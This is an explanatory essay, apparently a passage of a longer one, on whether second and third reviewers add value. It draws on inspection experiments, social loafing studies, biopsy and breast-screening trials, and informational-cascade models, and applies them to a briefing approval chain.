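
In repeat-inspection models, everything that passes one inspection usually goes on to the next, and the aim is to find the number of rounds that reaches a target quality or minimises cost. The standard measure of quality is the share of faulty items among those that pass every round. If each round always caught 80% of faults and rejected 5% of sound items, two rounds would cut that share from 10% to just under 0.5%. With the adjusted thresholds in the earlier table, reaching the same target takes four rounds. A planner who ignores the fault-rate effect could therefore order only half the rounds needed.

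Repeated inspection can still be worthwhile for critical parts. Embrey describes work by Harris and Chaney (1969) in which ten inspectors independently examined an electronic module. Detection of critical defects improved up to six inspections and then levelled off, while detection of less serious defects kept improving. Because the inspections were independent, the result is weak evidence of what a sixth inspector would find after five others had removed defects.

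In a separate experiment, Schlegel and colleagues (1973) compared one inspector with two on a conveyor task. People looked for faults among rings with small gaps during 45-minute sessions, and screens kept the paired inspectors from watching each other. The pair detected significantly more faults with no significant increase in false objections, roughly what Embrey would expect from combining their individual results. Their performance also declined less over the session, perhaps because they felt they were competing. Embrey notes that the rings were considerably easier to judge than most factory products.

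### Combining several inspectors' verdicts

In *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025) of the Politecnico di Torino calculated the chance that a factory accepts a batch, under different decision rules, when several blind inspectors judge a sample from it. A majority rule worked well even with moderate to high error rates. Requiring unanimous approval rejected too many batches unless the inspectors made very few mistakes.

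Suppose three inspectors check the same 20 garments, none of which has a fault. Each inspector wrongly objects to 5% of faultless garments, and the factory rejects the batch if it counts more than one garment as faulty. If one objection is enough to count a garment as faulty, the batch has a 20% chance of passing. If it takes two objections, the chance is 99%. Approval chains for long documents face a similar problem, because a long document gives each reviewer many opportunities to make a false objection.

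The order in which a factory combines verdicts can reverse the decision. Franceschini, Maisano and Mastrogiacomo (2025), in *Acceptance Sampling with Multiple Inspectors*, illustrate this with examples from an Italian haute-couture company. In a simplified case, three inspectors each find two faulty garments, six different garments in all, and the factory rejects any batch with more than one faulty garment. All three inspectors reject the batch if they judge it separately, but if they vote on each garment, no garment gets a majority of objections and the batch passes. A department should therefore collect the specific errors each reviewer found before it counts votes on the whole document.

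The company keeps its inspections blind so that each inspector remains fully responsible for their own work. Franceschini and colleagues support this by citing the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming, who thought that two full inspections were usually less reliable than one because each inspector depends on the other. Deming's explanation is about reduced effort, but the fault-rate effect would lower the second inspector's detection rate even if both remained fully responsible.

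### Correcting errors between two software inspections

Software teams can run two inspections in parallel on the same version of a program, or in sequence, with the programmer repairing the defects found in one inspection before the next begins. Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, note that repairing the defects the first team found may make others easier to see, while parallel inspection is faster and lets the programmer make all the repairs at once.

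In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (1997), Porter, Siy and colleagues compared ways of inspecting code during the development of a compiler at Lucent Technologies. Over 18 months they ran 88 inspections, drawing reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. They also randomly assigned the size of each team, whether one or two teams inspected the code, and, when there were two, whether the author repaired defects between the inspections. No reviewer served on both teams for the same code.

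Repair between inspections brought no clear improvement. Pairs of two-person teams found more defects with repair than without it, but the researchers had used repair only early in the project, when all inspections were finding more defects. Compared over the same period, the two arrangements performed alike. Repair also doubled these teams' median time until the final inspection meeting, from about 10 working days to 20. Authors complained that repair doubled their work, and the researchers stopped using it.

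The evidence is limited because only nine inspections included repair, five with one-person teams and four with two-person teams. Porter and colleagues didn't know how many defects the code contained, so they compared defects found per thousand lines of code rather than detection rates. In the one-person teams with repair, the second reviewer generally found fewer defects than the first. This could be because of the fault-rate effect or because there were fewer defects left to find.

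Two teams working without repair found almost no defects in common, so repair had very little duplicated work to prevent, which helps explain why it made little difference. The low overlap also makes it harder to explain the earlier finding from the same experiment that four reviewers did little better than two. Individual reviewers in the larger teams found as many defects as those in the smaller teams, and their lists overlapped just as little, which suggests that shared misses were not the reason. The larger teams discarded a higher proportion of reported defects at their meetings, and Porter and colleagues suspect that some of those were real.

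## Do reviewers search less after someone else has checked?

Reviewers sometimes search less when they can see that a reliable colleague has already checked the work. The effect was very large in one experiment and barely visible in another. A second reviewer may also find fewer errors for other reasons, such as the fault-rate effect, so the most useful experiments measure effort as well as errors found.

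Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant Systems Influences on Performance*, studied a routine search for errors in a document, a task similar to checking a briefing. According to Cymek's summary, people spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had reviewed the document before them, but not when the earlier reviewer was less reliable.

### Hiding or showing the first checker's results

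In 2022 the psychologists Dietlind Cymek and Dietrich Manzey published two experiments on sequential checking in a simulated chemical plant. Participants did three tasks at once, including checking the quality of chemical products. Some were the only checker, and others believed they were the first or second of two. The second checker could see the ratings of a highly reliable first checker in one experiment but not in the other.

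Cymek reports that when the ratings were hidden, checkers in both positions worked as hard as people checking alone. When the ratings were shown, the first checkers still worked that hard, but the second checkers put in less effort, an effect Cymek calls very large, and detected fewer defects. They didn't put the effort they saved into their other tasks.

Even with the ratings visible, the pair checked more products and found more defects than one person did. In the earlier example, two independent reviewers together find 96% of errors. Suppose the lawyer checks less carefully after seeing the analyst's initials and finds only 60% of the errors the analyst missed, instead of 80%. The second review then adds less, but the pair still find 92% of errors because everything the analyst found still counts. The pair can do worse than one person only if the analyst also checks less carefully, expecting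 the lawyer to catch whatever is left.

In sequential checks, first reviewers have shown little sign of searching less when they expect a second check. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, had people look for flaws in ultrasonic images of a copper part. Those who believed that someone else would repeat the inspection worked as hard as those who believed they were the only inspector.

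In 2024 Cymek tested both arrangements again without the competing tasks, using the blurred images described earlier. Participants searched 320 images for the letter E and had to ignore the letter F. When the first inspector's marks stayed hidden, the 60 participants again showed no loafing in either position. People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%. Cymek notes that this is slightly more than the 65% expected from two independent solo inspectors. But individual members of the pairs also found somewhat more targets than the solo inspectors did. If their misses were independent, their own detection rates would predict about 73% for the pair, so the misses probably overlapped a little.

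In the other experiment, with 57 participants, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from a partner. Cymek had scripted the marks to show every target in the first 240 images. The last 80 images had nine targets but no marks.

| Position | Seconds per image | Area inspected | Targets found in the last 80 images (of 9) | False objections in all 320 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7.62 | 88.7% | 3.21 | 1.58 |
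| First | 8.89 | 91.3% | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Second, with marks visible | 7.02 | 87.3% | 3.05 | 0.42 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time inspecting than first inspectors did. But social loafing is defined by comparison with people working alone, and second inspectors didn't spend significantly less time than solo inspectors. About two thirds of the gap between first and second inspectors came from first inspectors taking longer than solo inspectors. The groups didn't differ significantly in the number of targets they found.

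The clearest effect was that second inspectors made false objections far less often than either of the other groups. For three quarters of the session, every target was already marked, so any mark a second inspector added was wrong. They may have learned to require more evidence before adding one.

A visible check may reduce effort more than this experiment suggests. The partner suddenly stopped marking anything, and the second inspectors searched slightly more of each image in the last block, probably because they had noticed the misses. A reviewer is less likely to notice that a colleague has overlooked one false citation when the colleague has corrected everything else.

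Cymek also found that pairs performed about equally well in the two experiments and concluded that neither arrangement was clearly better. The second experiment is a weak test of that conclusion because Cymek formed its pairs afterwards, combining the results of real first inspectors with those of second inspectors who had seen only scripted marks. In the last block, the second inspectors saw no marks, although the first inspectors had found four of the nine targets on average. The combined score therefore can't show how well a pair performs when the second inspector sees what the first really found.

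Workload might explain why visible results had a much larger effect in 2022. Cymek suggests that people with several tasks have more reason to save effort on a shared one, which would matter for a busy department head. But this explanation doesn't account for why the participants in 2022 put no more effort into their other tasks.

### Working in parallel

Two people can also check at the same time without seeing each other's results. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), tested this with 36 people in a simulated control room. While doing two other tasks, participants monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of chemical reactions. To verify a diagnosis fully, they had to open two readings. Half of them worked alone. The others shared the monitoring with a partner behind a partition, and neither partner would learn what the other had found.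 The researchers told these pairs that only the team's performance would count.

Of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112 on average and people with a partner checked 85. Together, two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than the 112 for one person alone. If two people had each checked 112 and skipped diagnoses independently, they would have covered about 137. So loafing seems to have removed roughly half the benefit of a second person. With only nine pairs, though, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real gain of 13 checks.

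The automated system never made a mistake in that experiment, so the researchers could count checks but not missed failures. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) measured both. People with a partner made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair's combined results were no better than one person's. So working in parallel isn't enough to prevent loafing.

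A second reviewer would normally still help even if sharing the work made each person find 25% fewer failures. If one person alone finds 80% of failures and each partner in a pair finds 60%, the pair together still finds 84%, provided their misses are independent. The benefit can disappear only if a person working alone finds at least 89% of failures, which leaves little room for improvement, or if the partners tend to miss the same failures.

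Cymek told another group to expect feedback on their individual performance after the experiment. Its members checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and their teams did better than single people. Feedback that hadn't arrived yet can't have taught them anything, so expecting their own work to be judged seems to have been enough. Conte and Jacobs likewise found that accountability can increase accuracy and the time people spend on a task.

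It isn't clear why partners loafed in these experiments when blind sequential checkers did not. Workload alone can't explain it, because the blind checkers in the 2022 study also had competing tasks. The experiments also differed in what people checked and whether partners worked at the same time.

Working more closely together doesn't seem to help either. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to find misrouted trains. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who collaborated. This fits with loafing, but collaborating partners may also have persuaded each other of wrong answers.

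An earlier review by a partly overlapping team, *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023), reached a more negative conclusion about second checks in general. It found nine studies from outside healthcare, including work on aviation, chemical manufacturing and proofreading, and two people didn't detect errors better than one in any of them. The review doesn't show that second checks are useless, because Cymek's 2024 experiments, published after it, found large gains from a second person. Solo inspectors in those experiments found only about 40% of the targets, so a second person had many left to find.

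### When loafing grows

Karau and Williams (1993) reviewed the research on social loafing and proposed a general explanation. As Cymek and colleagues summarize it, people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to help produce a result they value. People should therefore loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when they expect their partner to do well, when their work only duplicates their partner's, and when the task seems unimportant.

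The department head's situation encourages loafing. Two capable officials have already approved the briefing, and a third reading largely repeats theirs. If the false citation reaches the minister, three people will share the blame.

Showing the lawyer the analyst's verdict can lead the analyst to put in more effort and the lawyer to put in less. The analyst has a reason to be careful because the lawyer will see their work and can judge it more easily. The lawyer learns how good the analyst is and how little seems left to add. This could explain why, compared with solo inspectors in the 2024 experiment, first inspectors took longer and second inspectors took less time, although neither difference was statistically significant.

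The same explanation predicts that a mediocre colleague will keep the next reviewer alert, as Conte and Jacobs found. Bertović tested the effect of reputation separately from performance. One group of second inspectors learned that their predecessor was highly experienced, and another learned only that there had been a predecessor. In both groups, the predecessor had found just 66% of the flaws. Bertović reports that the inspectors who followed the supposedly experienced colleague did better, while Cymek describes the same experiment as finding no difference in detection. On either account, a good reputation caused no loafing. Cymek interprets the result to mean that the predecessor's actual misses mattered more than the description. Both groups had a predecessor, so the comparison can't show whether second inspectors did less than they would have alone.

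Adding more reviewers to a chain may make the review less reliable. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan (2004), who assumed, without measuring it, that each added person lowers everyone's individual reliability by about 15%. Under that assumption, teams of two or three would still do better than one person, but performance would then decline until larger teams did worse than a single operator.

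Researchers disagree about how far laboratory results apply at work. Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues, in *In field settings group members (often) show effort gains*, argue that psychologists came to see loafing as almost inevitable partly because they relied on laboratory experiments. Cymek suspects that laboratory experiments could also understate loafing, because participants feel observed. Officials have careers and reputations at stake, which could make them more careful than students, but they also have other work and may review hundreds of briefings without anyone checking the quality of their reviews.

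### Looking but not seeing

A reviewer can search as long and as widely as before but pay less attention. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) encountered this possibility in *Lean back or lean in?*, where they had expected to find less effort. They analysed data from 42 students who searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. As in Cymek's other image searches, the students had to uncover each image with the mouse.

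One group received boards that a robot arm called Panda had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. The other group saw no marks and believed the robot was inspecting different boards. The robot only moved a webcam over trays of boards, and the researchers supplied the marks. Each quarter of the session contained 24 defects. The robot appeared to find all of them in the first three quarters and to miss five in the last.

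Students working after the robot found an average of 3.30 of the five defects it had missed, compared with 4.23 for students working alone. Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of each image, took around 19 seconds per image at the start and 11 seconds by the end, and said they had worked hard.

The researchers suggest that students who followed the robot kept moving the mouse as usual but thought less about what it revealed. They call this "looking but not seeing" and compare it to findings from two earlier studies. Manzey and colleagues (2012) found that some people using an automated assistant opened the information that would have exposed an error, yet missed the error and couldn't say what the information had been. Sarter and colleagues (2007) found that most pilots in their study looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but didn't notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

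The evidence for a difference in detection is borderline. Each student had only five chances to find a defect the robot had missed, and the averages imply that 20 students worked after the robot and 22 worked alone. The researchers report a p-value of .029, the probability of a difference at least this large if the robot had no effect. But their test statistic, Z = −1.83, gives a p-value of about .034 in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and .067 in a two-sided test, which counts differences in either direction.

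The reported p-value of .029 therefore fits only a one-sided version of the test, and even then not exactly. The reported Z of −1.83 may be an error for −1.89, which would match both the p-value and the reported effect size (r = .292). With that correction, the two-sided p-value would be .059, above the usual threshold of .05. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted that students working after the robot would do worse, but the result needs a larger replication. Students also signed up for either a "human–robot-collaboration study" or a "visual-inspection study", so the groups may have differed from the start.

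If the difference is real, inattention is only one possible cause. The statistical tests of area and time excluded the last quarter of the session, the only part in which the robot missed any defects. They also used averages for whole images. A student might have spent longer on the robot's marks and less time on the rest of the board without changing the total. A better test would measure whether students uncovered each missed defect and how long they kept it in view.

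Gaps in the search probably can't explain the whole result. If students left 10% of each image blurred and defects were spread evenly, they would have failed to uncover about half a defect out of five, but those working after the robot missed 1.7. Some may have seen a scratch but judged it harmless because the robot, which had been right 72 times in a row, hadn't marked it.

Logs of the pages reviewers open can show a fall in effort but not in attention. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch suggest using recordings of brain activity to measure mental engagement in future experiments. A department could more easily check attention by asking the lawyer what a cited study found, which would be hard to answer if the study didn't exist.

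Individual feedback has the same problem. If the department judges reviewers by how many pages they open, reviewers have a reason to open more pages but not to read them carefully. Feedback on the errors each person found and missed would also reward careful reading, but the department would first have to recheck a sample of briefings thoroughly enough to find what the reviewers missed.

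## Do reviewers agree more when they see an earlier verdict?

A colleague's verdict can sway even a careful reviewer. Doctors giving second opinions on skin biopsies move towards the first opinion when they can see it, and breast-screening readers agree with an objection more often when they can see it. The evidence that a visible approval has the same effect is weaker, which matters because later reviewers in an approval chain rarely see any other verdict.

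### Second opinions on skin biopsies

*Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore et al., 2022) reports a randomised trial with 149 dermatopathologists, who diagnose skin disease from tissue samples. Each participant classified 18 biopsies on a five-class scale from benign to invasive melanoma. A year or more later, they classified the same biopsies again without being told that they were the same. This time, for a random subset of cases, they also saw another qualified dermatopathologist's diagnosis. For the rest, the researchers told them that no earlier diagnosis was available.

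The diagnosis shown always differed from the participant's own first one and was randomly chosen to be more or less severe. Doctors often change their minds about a difficult slide anyway, so the researchers compared these cases with ones shown without a diagnosis. Participants who saw a more severe diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely to make their own more severe (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73), and those who saw a less severe one were 1.38 times as likely to make theirs less severe (1.19 to 1.59). For example, if 20 of every 100 diagnoses would have become more severe on a second reading anyway, about 30 would do so after the doctor saw a more severe diagnosis.

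Before the trial, 31% of the participating doctors said that first opinions did not influence them at all, but they were influenced anyway. MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* reports that a more severe first diagnosis made these doctors 1.29 times as likely to raise their own, compared with 1.64 times for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A less severe first diagnosis had nearly the same effect on both groups.

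Participants also changed diagnoses that were correct according to the consensus of three experts. When a participant's first diagnosis was right, seeing a more severe opinion made them 1.96 times as likely to raise it, and seeing a less severe one made them 1.37 times as likely to lower it. When the first diagnosis was wrong, the figures were 1.46 and 1.32. These differences don't show that doctors who were right were easier to sway. The interval around 1.96 is wide (1.31 to 2.93) and includes 1.46. Doctors who were right the first time may also have raised their diagnoses less often when left alone, so a few extra changes would produce a large ratio.

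The trial also does not show that seeing a first opinion makes second opinions less accurate overall. Every displayed diagnosis contradicted the participant's own, so it was wrong whenever the participant had been right. In ordinary practice, the first doctor will sometimes be right where the second would have erred, and following the first opinion then prevents a mistake. Measuring the net effect requires directly comparing blind and visible panels, as Kerr and colleagues did with 100 similar biopsies.

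Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, suggests in the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis* that the effects may have been so large because these biopsies are very hard to diagnose. An earlier approval would presumably influence reviewers less when they check whether a column of figures adds up than when they judge whether a legal risk is acceptable.

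Reviewers may sometimes agree out of courtesy. Joann Elmore told The Medical Republic (*Should doctors be blinded to first opinions?*) that clinicians who know the first diagnosis want to support the colleague who made it and avoid upsetting them. A doctor with that motive could sign a diagnosis they privately disagree with.

### Visible objections and visible approvals in breast screening

Cooper and colleagues could separate the two kinds of verdict, because second readers in English breast screening see both recalls and non-recalls. Their data covered 1,119,191 women. For women attending their first screen, second readers objected at these rates:

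| First reader's verdict | Second reader objects, first verdict hidden | Second reader objects, first verdict visible |
|---|---|---|
| Objection | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Approval | 2.33% | 2.32% |

Second readers were about five percentage points more likely to object when they could see that the first reader had objected, but seeing an approval had no measurable effect. These estimates come from a model that adjusts for the woman's age and for differences between readers and centres. The raw counts for all the women show the same pattern. Second readers disagreed with 38.6% of objections when they couldn't see them and 33.0% when they could. After an approval, they objected in about 1.7% of cases whether or not they could see it.

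The extra agreement matters because disagreements go to arbitration and agreed recalls usually don't. First readers in the visible group recalled 39,407 women. If visibility caused the whole gap of 5.6 percentage points, it kept about 2,200 disagreements from reaching an arbiter. Seeing the first readers' recalls also doesn't seem to have helped second readers notice cancers. They recalled more women than blind second readers did but detected cancers at about the same rate, 8.3 per 1,000 women compared with 8.4.

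One likely reason for the difference is that an objection is much stronger evidence than an approval when errors are rare. In the blind group, about 1.1% of women had a cancer that screening found or that appeared within three years. Screening confirmed a cancer in about 16% of the women the first reader recalled, while the first reader missed a cancer in only about 0.3% of the women they approved. Second readers also know that about 95% of women get an approval, so they expect to see one.

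Even a small effect of seeing an earlier approval would matter, because a second reader can catch something new only by objecting to what the first approved. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that in a Dutch cancer screening programme where both readers worked blind, second readers recalled 612 women whom the first readers had not. Of these women, 82 had cancer, which was 12% of all the cancers that screening found.

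Cooper and colleagues' data can't rule out a small effect. The two rates of objection after an approval are each uncertain by about 8% of their value. The centres where verdicts were visible may also have been more willing to recall women in general. Their first readers, who had no earlier verdict to see, recalled 5.35% of women, compared with 5.09% where verdicts were hidden. If their second readers were more willing to recall by the same proportion, they would have objected to about 2.45% of approved women without any influence from the first reader. They objected to 2.32%, which would mean that visible approvals discouraged about one objection in twenty.

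Other experiments give more reason for caution about approvals. In the biopsy trial, the nearest thing to an approval was a less severe diagnosis, and seeing one pulled participants towards it. In Cymek's 2024 experiment, second inspectors who could see the marks of a partner who seemed never to miss a target made far fewer false objections than people working alone. A visible approval may have little influence when most items are plainly sound, but more when the item is ambiguous or the earlier reviewer has an excellent record.

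### What happened to the women

Hiding the first verdict went with slightly fewer recalls and no clear change in the number of cancers found.

| Outcome | First verdict hidden | First verdict visible |
|---|---|---|
| First reader objects | 5.09% | 5.35% |
| Second reader objects | 4.73% | 5.18% |
| Recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
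| Share of known cancers that screening detected | 82.4% | 82.6% |

For a woman of average age who had attended screening before, the adjusted odds of recall were 13% lower when the second reader was blind. The adjusted odds of detecting a cancer were 3% higher, but could plausibly have been anywhere from 3% lower to 9% higher. In the blind group, a larger share of recalled women had cancer, mainly because readers recalled fewer healthy women.

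It isn't clear how much of this is due to hiding the verdicts. At 37 of the 43 centres, more than 95% of readings used the same setting, so the study largely compares one set of centres with another. The gap between first readers, 0.26 percentage points, is more than half the 0.45-point gap between second readers. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the centres with blind reading may have had more experienced readers or served different populations. First readers may also behave differently when they know a colleague will see their decision. At the six centres that used both settings, the odds of recall were again 12% lower with a blind second reader, so differences between centres are less likely to explain the whole result. But the setting wasn't assigned at random there either, because the first reader chose it and the second could change it.

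The extra agreement with objections is harder to explain by differences between centres. If second readers at the visible centres had been more willing to recall women in general, they should also have objected more often after approvals, but they didn't.

### When is it reasonable to defer?

The lawyer in the department might defer to the analyst for a good reason, which is that the analyst is usually right. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 briefings contain a serious error, and that each reviewer working independently objects to 80% of the flawed briefings and 5% of the sound ones. The analyst approves 40 flawed briefings and 760 sound ones, so an approval lowers the risk of a serious error from 20% to 5%. What the lawyer's approval adds depends on how the lawyer reached it:

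| How the lawyer reviews the 800 briefings | Flawed briefings approved | Sound briefings approved | Risk after both approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 8 | 722 | 1.1% |
| Copies the analyst half the time | 24 | 741 | 3.1% |
| Always copies the analyst | 40 | 760 | 5% |

The cover sheet has the same two sets of initials in all three cases. A department head who assumes the lawyer worked independently will estimate the risk at about 1 in 90 when it could be 1 in 20.

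An independent lawyer objects to 70 of the 800 briefings that the analyst approved. Of these 70, 32 are flawed and 38 are sound, so only 46% of the objections are right. A lawyer who wanted only to be right as often as possible, and could not investigate further, should therefore approve all 800.

The department should still want the objections. They stop 32 serious errors but require rechecking 38 sound briefings, which is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a false objection.

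The department head faces a harder version of the same choice. If the analyst and the lawyer approved independently, an objection from an equally able department head would be right only 15% of the time. If the lawyer merely copied the analyst, the objection would be right 46% of the time. A department head who mistakes the lawyer's initials for a second check may therefore dismiss a well-founded doubt.

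### Informational cascades

Two papers published in 1992 showed how sensible people who choose one after another can all make the same mistake by learning from earlier choices. One of them, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), defines an informational cascade as a situation in which a person's action no longer depends on their private information.

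In their simplest model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person gets an equally reliable private clue and can see what earlier people chose, but not their clues. The first person follows their own clue. If the second person's clue points the other way, the two clues cancel out and the second person chooses at random. If the first two people make the same choice, the third should follow them even with a contrary clue, because their choices together are stronger evidence than one clue. The third person's choice therefore reveals nothing about the third person's clue, so the fourth person and everyone after that are in the same position as the third.

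If each clue is right 80% of the time, the first two people have a 12% chance of starting a wrong cascade, and a long line has about a 14% chance of ending up in one. A person deciding alone would be wrong 20% of the time, so watching others helps. But nine people who voted blind and took the majority view would be wrong only 2% of the time. The long line does worse because almost all of its members' clues go unused.

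Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives an example with two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is the better one. Of 100 people, 99 receive a clue favouring B, but the one whose clue favours A chooses first and goes to A. For the second person, the two clues cancel out, so they rely on the initial 51% and also go to A. The third person learns nothing from that choice and does the same. All 100 eat at A, although their combined information makes it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed only their own clue, the third would have gone to B, and so would everyone after. Banerjee shows that a large enough group can do better if the first several people choose without seeing anyone else's choice.

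With only two people, herding of this kind does no harm, because the second person can infer the first person's clue from their choice and so has all the available information. In these models, a department loses nothing when the lawyer takes the analyst's initials into account, but the department head learns nothing from the lawyer's approval. The models also assume that later reviewers recognize when an earlier choice was uninformative. A real department head who counts every set of initials as a separate check would do worse than the theory predicts.

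People do behave this way in the laboratory, at least in a task built to match the theory. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, drew items from one of two urns and paid participants for correctly guessing which urn it was. Each participant saw a private draw and heard the earlier participants' guesses. Cascades formed in most rounds where following the earlier guesses was the rational choice. Unlike reviewers, the participants could not explain their guesses or seek more evidence.

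### Agreeing to protect a reputation

People may also follow a colleague because of how disagreeing would make them look. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled managers who care about their reputation in the job market. These managers may copy each other's investments and ignore substantial information of their own, which is rational for them but bad for society. Scharfstein and Stein also discuss how the model applies to decisions within firms.

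Their argument assumes that able managers all see parts of the same truth, while the others see only noise. Two able managers are therefore more likely to agree, so a manager who contradicts a colleague risks looking less able. In *Reputational Herding*, Moreno de Barreda (2011) summarises the argument as saying that managers who make the same decision as others share the blame if it goes wrong. This kind of herding needs only two people, whereas a harmful cascade needs more.

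In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the earlier paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) proved that managers can herd even if able managers' clues are no more alike than other managers' clues. In the simplest case, evaluators think better of a manager whose choice matches how the investment turned out. The manager therefore makes the choice that matches whichever outcome seems more likely, even if that means investing when the possible loss is so large that the employer would rather not.

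The lawyer in the worked example has the same conflict of interest. When the analyst has approved a briefing but the lawyer's own evidence suggests it is unsound, the briefing is still 54% likely to be sound. If the department judges the lawyer only by how often their verdicts prove correct, the lawyer should approve. But the department should prefer an objection, because a missed error does more harm than a false objection. In practice, the incentive to approve may be even stronger, because the analyst can expose a false objection the same afternoon by producing the study, while a missed error may never be noticed.

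### How approval chains differ from the models

In the basic cascade models, a run of identical choices can be all approvals or all rejections. An approval chain in which one objection stops the work can produce only a run of approvals. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which researchers submit a paper to one journal after another until one accepts it. A referee who learns the paper's history therefore sees only rejections.

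The most important difference is that reviewers choose how hard to look, while the models give everyone one clue without effort. Banerjee considers this assumption probably the model's most serious departure from reality and expects that people who had to work for their information would rely on each other even more. Bikhchandani and colleagues sketch a version in which people gather information only until a cascade starts and then imitate. Deference can therefore also reduce effort, since a lawyer who intends to approve whatever the annex contains has no reason to open it.

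But a reviewer can also check when something seems wrong. A diner outside two unfamiliar restaurants has to guess, so it makes sense to follow the crowd. The lawyer who suspects a citation can search for the study, and ten minutes' work may turn a 46% suspicion into near certainty. When checking takes so little time, the lawyer rarely has to choose between trusting the analyst and trusting a first impression, and deferring without checking is much harder to defend.

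Reviewers can also give reasons. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their basic model with one in which people see each other's clues as well as their choices. Everyone later in the line can then see a contrary clue, even if the person who received it followed the crowd, and enough such clues will eventually change what people do. The lawyer could do the same by approving the briefing with a note: "Could not find the study in footnote 12; assume the analyst has a copy." The department head would then know about a problem that initials alone would have hidden, and would know what to ask the analyst.

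Letting reviewers choose from more than two verdicts would help for the same reason. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by Lee (1991) that behaviour generally converges on the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range of actions. A lawyer who records 60% confidence in a briefing tells the next reviewer more than one who can only sign or refuse.

Cascades are also easy to break. A wrong cascade rests on the choices of the first few people, however many have followed them, so new public evidence can overturn it even if that evidence is weaker than one person's private clue. If a librarian reports that no catalogue lists the study, the department head should give that report more weight than any number of copied approvals.

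Thirty years before the biopsy trial, Bikhchandani and colleagues suggested that withholding the first opinion from a second doctor may be wise. Elmore and colleagues reached the same conclusion for cases where the aim is an independent diagnosis, although more than 60% of their participants preferred to see the first report. Ruifeng Guo, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, objected in MDedge that the first report sometimes contains critical information the second doctor needs. His objection supports passing on the facts in a report, but not necessarily its verdict. Nima Mesbah Ardakani, a dermatopathologist in Perth, told The Medical Republic that he and his colleagues read the first opinion only after forming their own. They still want to know it because a difference that would affect treatment needs a clear explanation.

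## Does hiding earlier verdicts improve the result?

Reviewers disagree more often when they can't see each other's verdicts. Whether this improves the final decision depends on how those disagreements are resolved. Blind and visible review were about equally accurate when panels of pathologists settled disagreements by majority. In a Dutch screening programme that recalled every woman its readers disagreed about, blind reading caught a larger share of cancers but also led to more healthy women being sent for tests.

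### Panels of three pathologists

In *Histopathological Diagnosis of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022) used 4,510 diagnoses by 225 dermatopathologists to compare three ways of diagnosing the same 100 skin biopsies. The biopsies were diagnosed by one doctor alone, by three doctors who couldn't see each other's diagnoses, or by three doctors in sequence. In the sequence, the second doctor saw the first diagnosis and the third saw both earlier ones, with a note that each came from an experienced colleague. A panel's diagnosis was the class that at least two members chose, or the middle one if all three differed. The researchers counted it as accurate if it matched the consensus of three experts.

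| | One doctor | Three, blind | Three, earlier diagnoses visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate diagnoses | 65.3% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| Panels that agreed unanimously | – | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| Wrong panels that agreed unanimously | – | 19.0% | 29.9% |
| Panels with three different diagnoses | – | 9.4% | 4.6% |

Both kinds of panel did about four percentage points better than a single doctor, and neither was clearly better than the other. The same was true for the 45 most challenging biopsies. But the 95% confidence interval for the blind panels runs from 66.3% to 72.1%, so the study could have missed a difference of two or three points. It also didn't randomly assign doctors to blind or visible review. The blind diagnoses came from an earlier study, and the doctors who gave the visible second and third opinions had slightly more experience.

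The majority rule helps to explain how visible panels could agree more without becoming less accurate. Once the first two doctors have chosen the same class, the third can't change the panel's diagnosis, so deferring to them only makes the panel unanimous. But in an approval chain, the department head can still stop a briefing that the analyst and the lawyer have both approved, so deferring to them can let an error through.

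Blind review did make agreement more informative. Combining the figures in the table shows that roughly 6 of every 100 blind panels were unanimous and wrong, and 25 were divided and wrong, compared with 9 and 21 for visible panels. If a hospital sent every divided case to another expert, that expert would therefore review about 81% of the blind panels' errors, compared with 70% of the visible panels' errors. The hospital would also have to send 50 of every 100 cases instead of 40, and in about 6 of the 10 extra cases the panel would already have been right.

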